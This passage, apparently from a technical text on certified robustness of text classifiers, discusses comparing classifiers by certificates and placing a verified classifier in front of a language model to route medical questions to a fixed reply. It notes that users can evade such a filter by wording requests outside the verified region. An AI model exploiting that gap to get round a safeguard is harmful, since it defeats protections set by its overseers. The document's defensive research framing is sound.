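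Certificates are also useful for comparing classifiers on the same texts and the same set of word substitutions. Unsuitable words in the set make every classifier look more fragile, but the comparison can still show which one depends less on exact wording. The comparison is fair only if the method is about equally tight for each classifier, as enumeration is. Even then, a classifier can look more robust because it is insensitive to differences that should change its prediction, so the comparison should include clean accuracy and tests such as negation.

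Casadio and colleagues propose placing a small verified classifier in front of a large language model. If the classifier labels a question as medical, the user gets a fixed, carefully written reply. Current verifiers can verify the small classifier but not the language model. The proof is useful mainly before deployment, when nobody knows which questions will arrive, because once a question has arrived, running the classifier gives its label without any proof.

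A certificate for a limited region is much less useful against someone who can write freely. A spammer doesn't have to use the defender's synonym list, and a user who wants medical advice can ask for it in words unlike any of the generated variants. In such cases the certificate rules out only evasion within the region, and the defender still needs to test paraphrases outside it.
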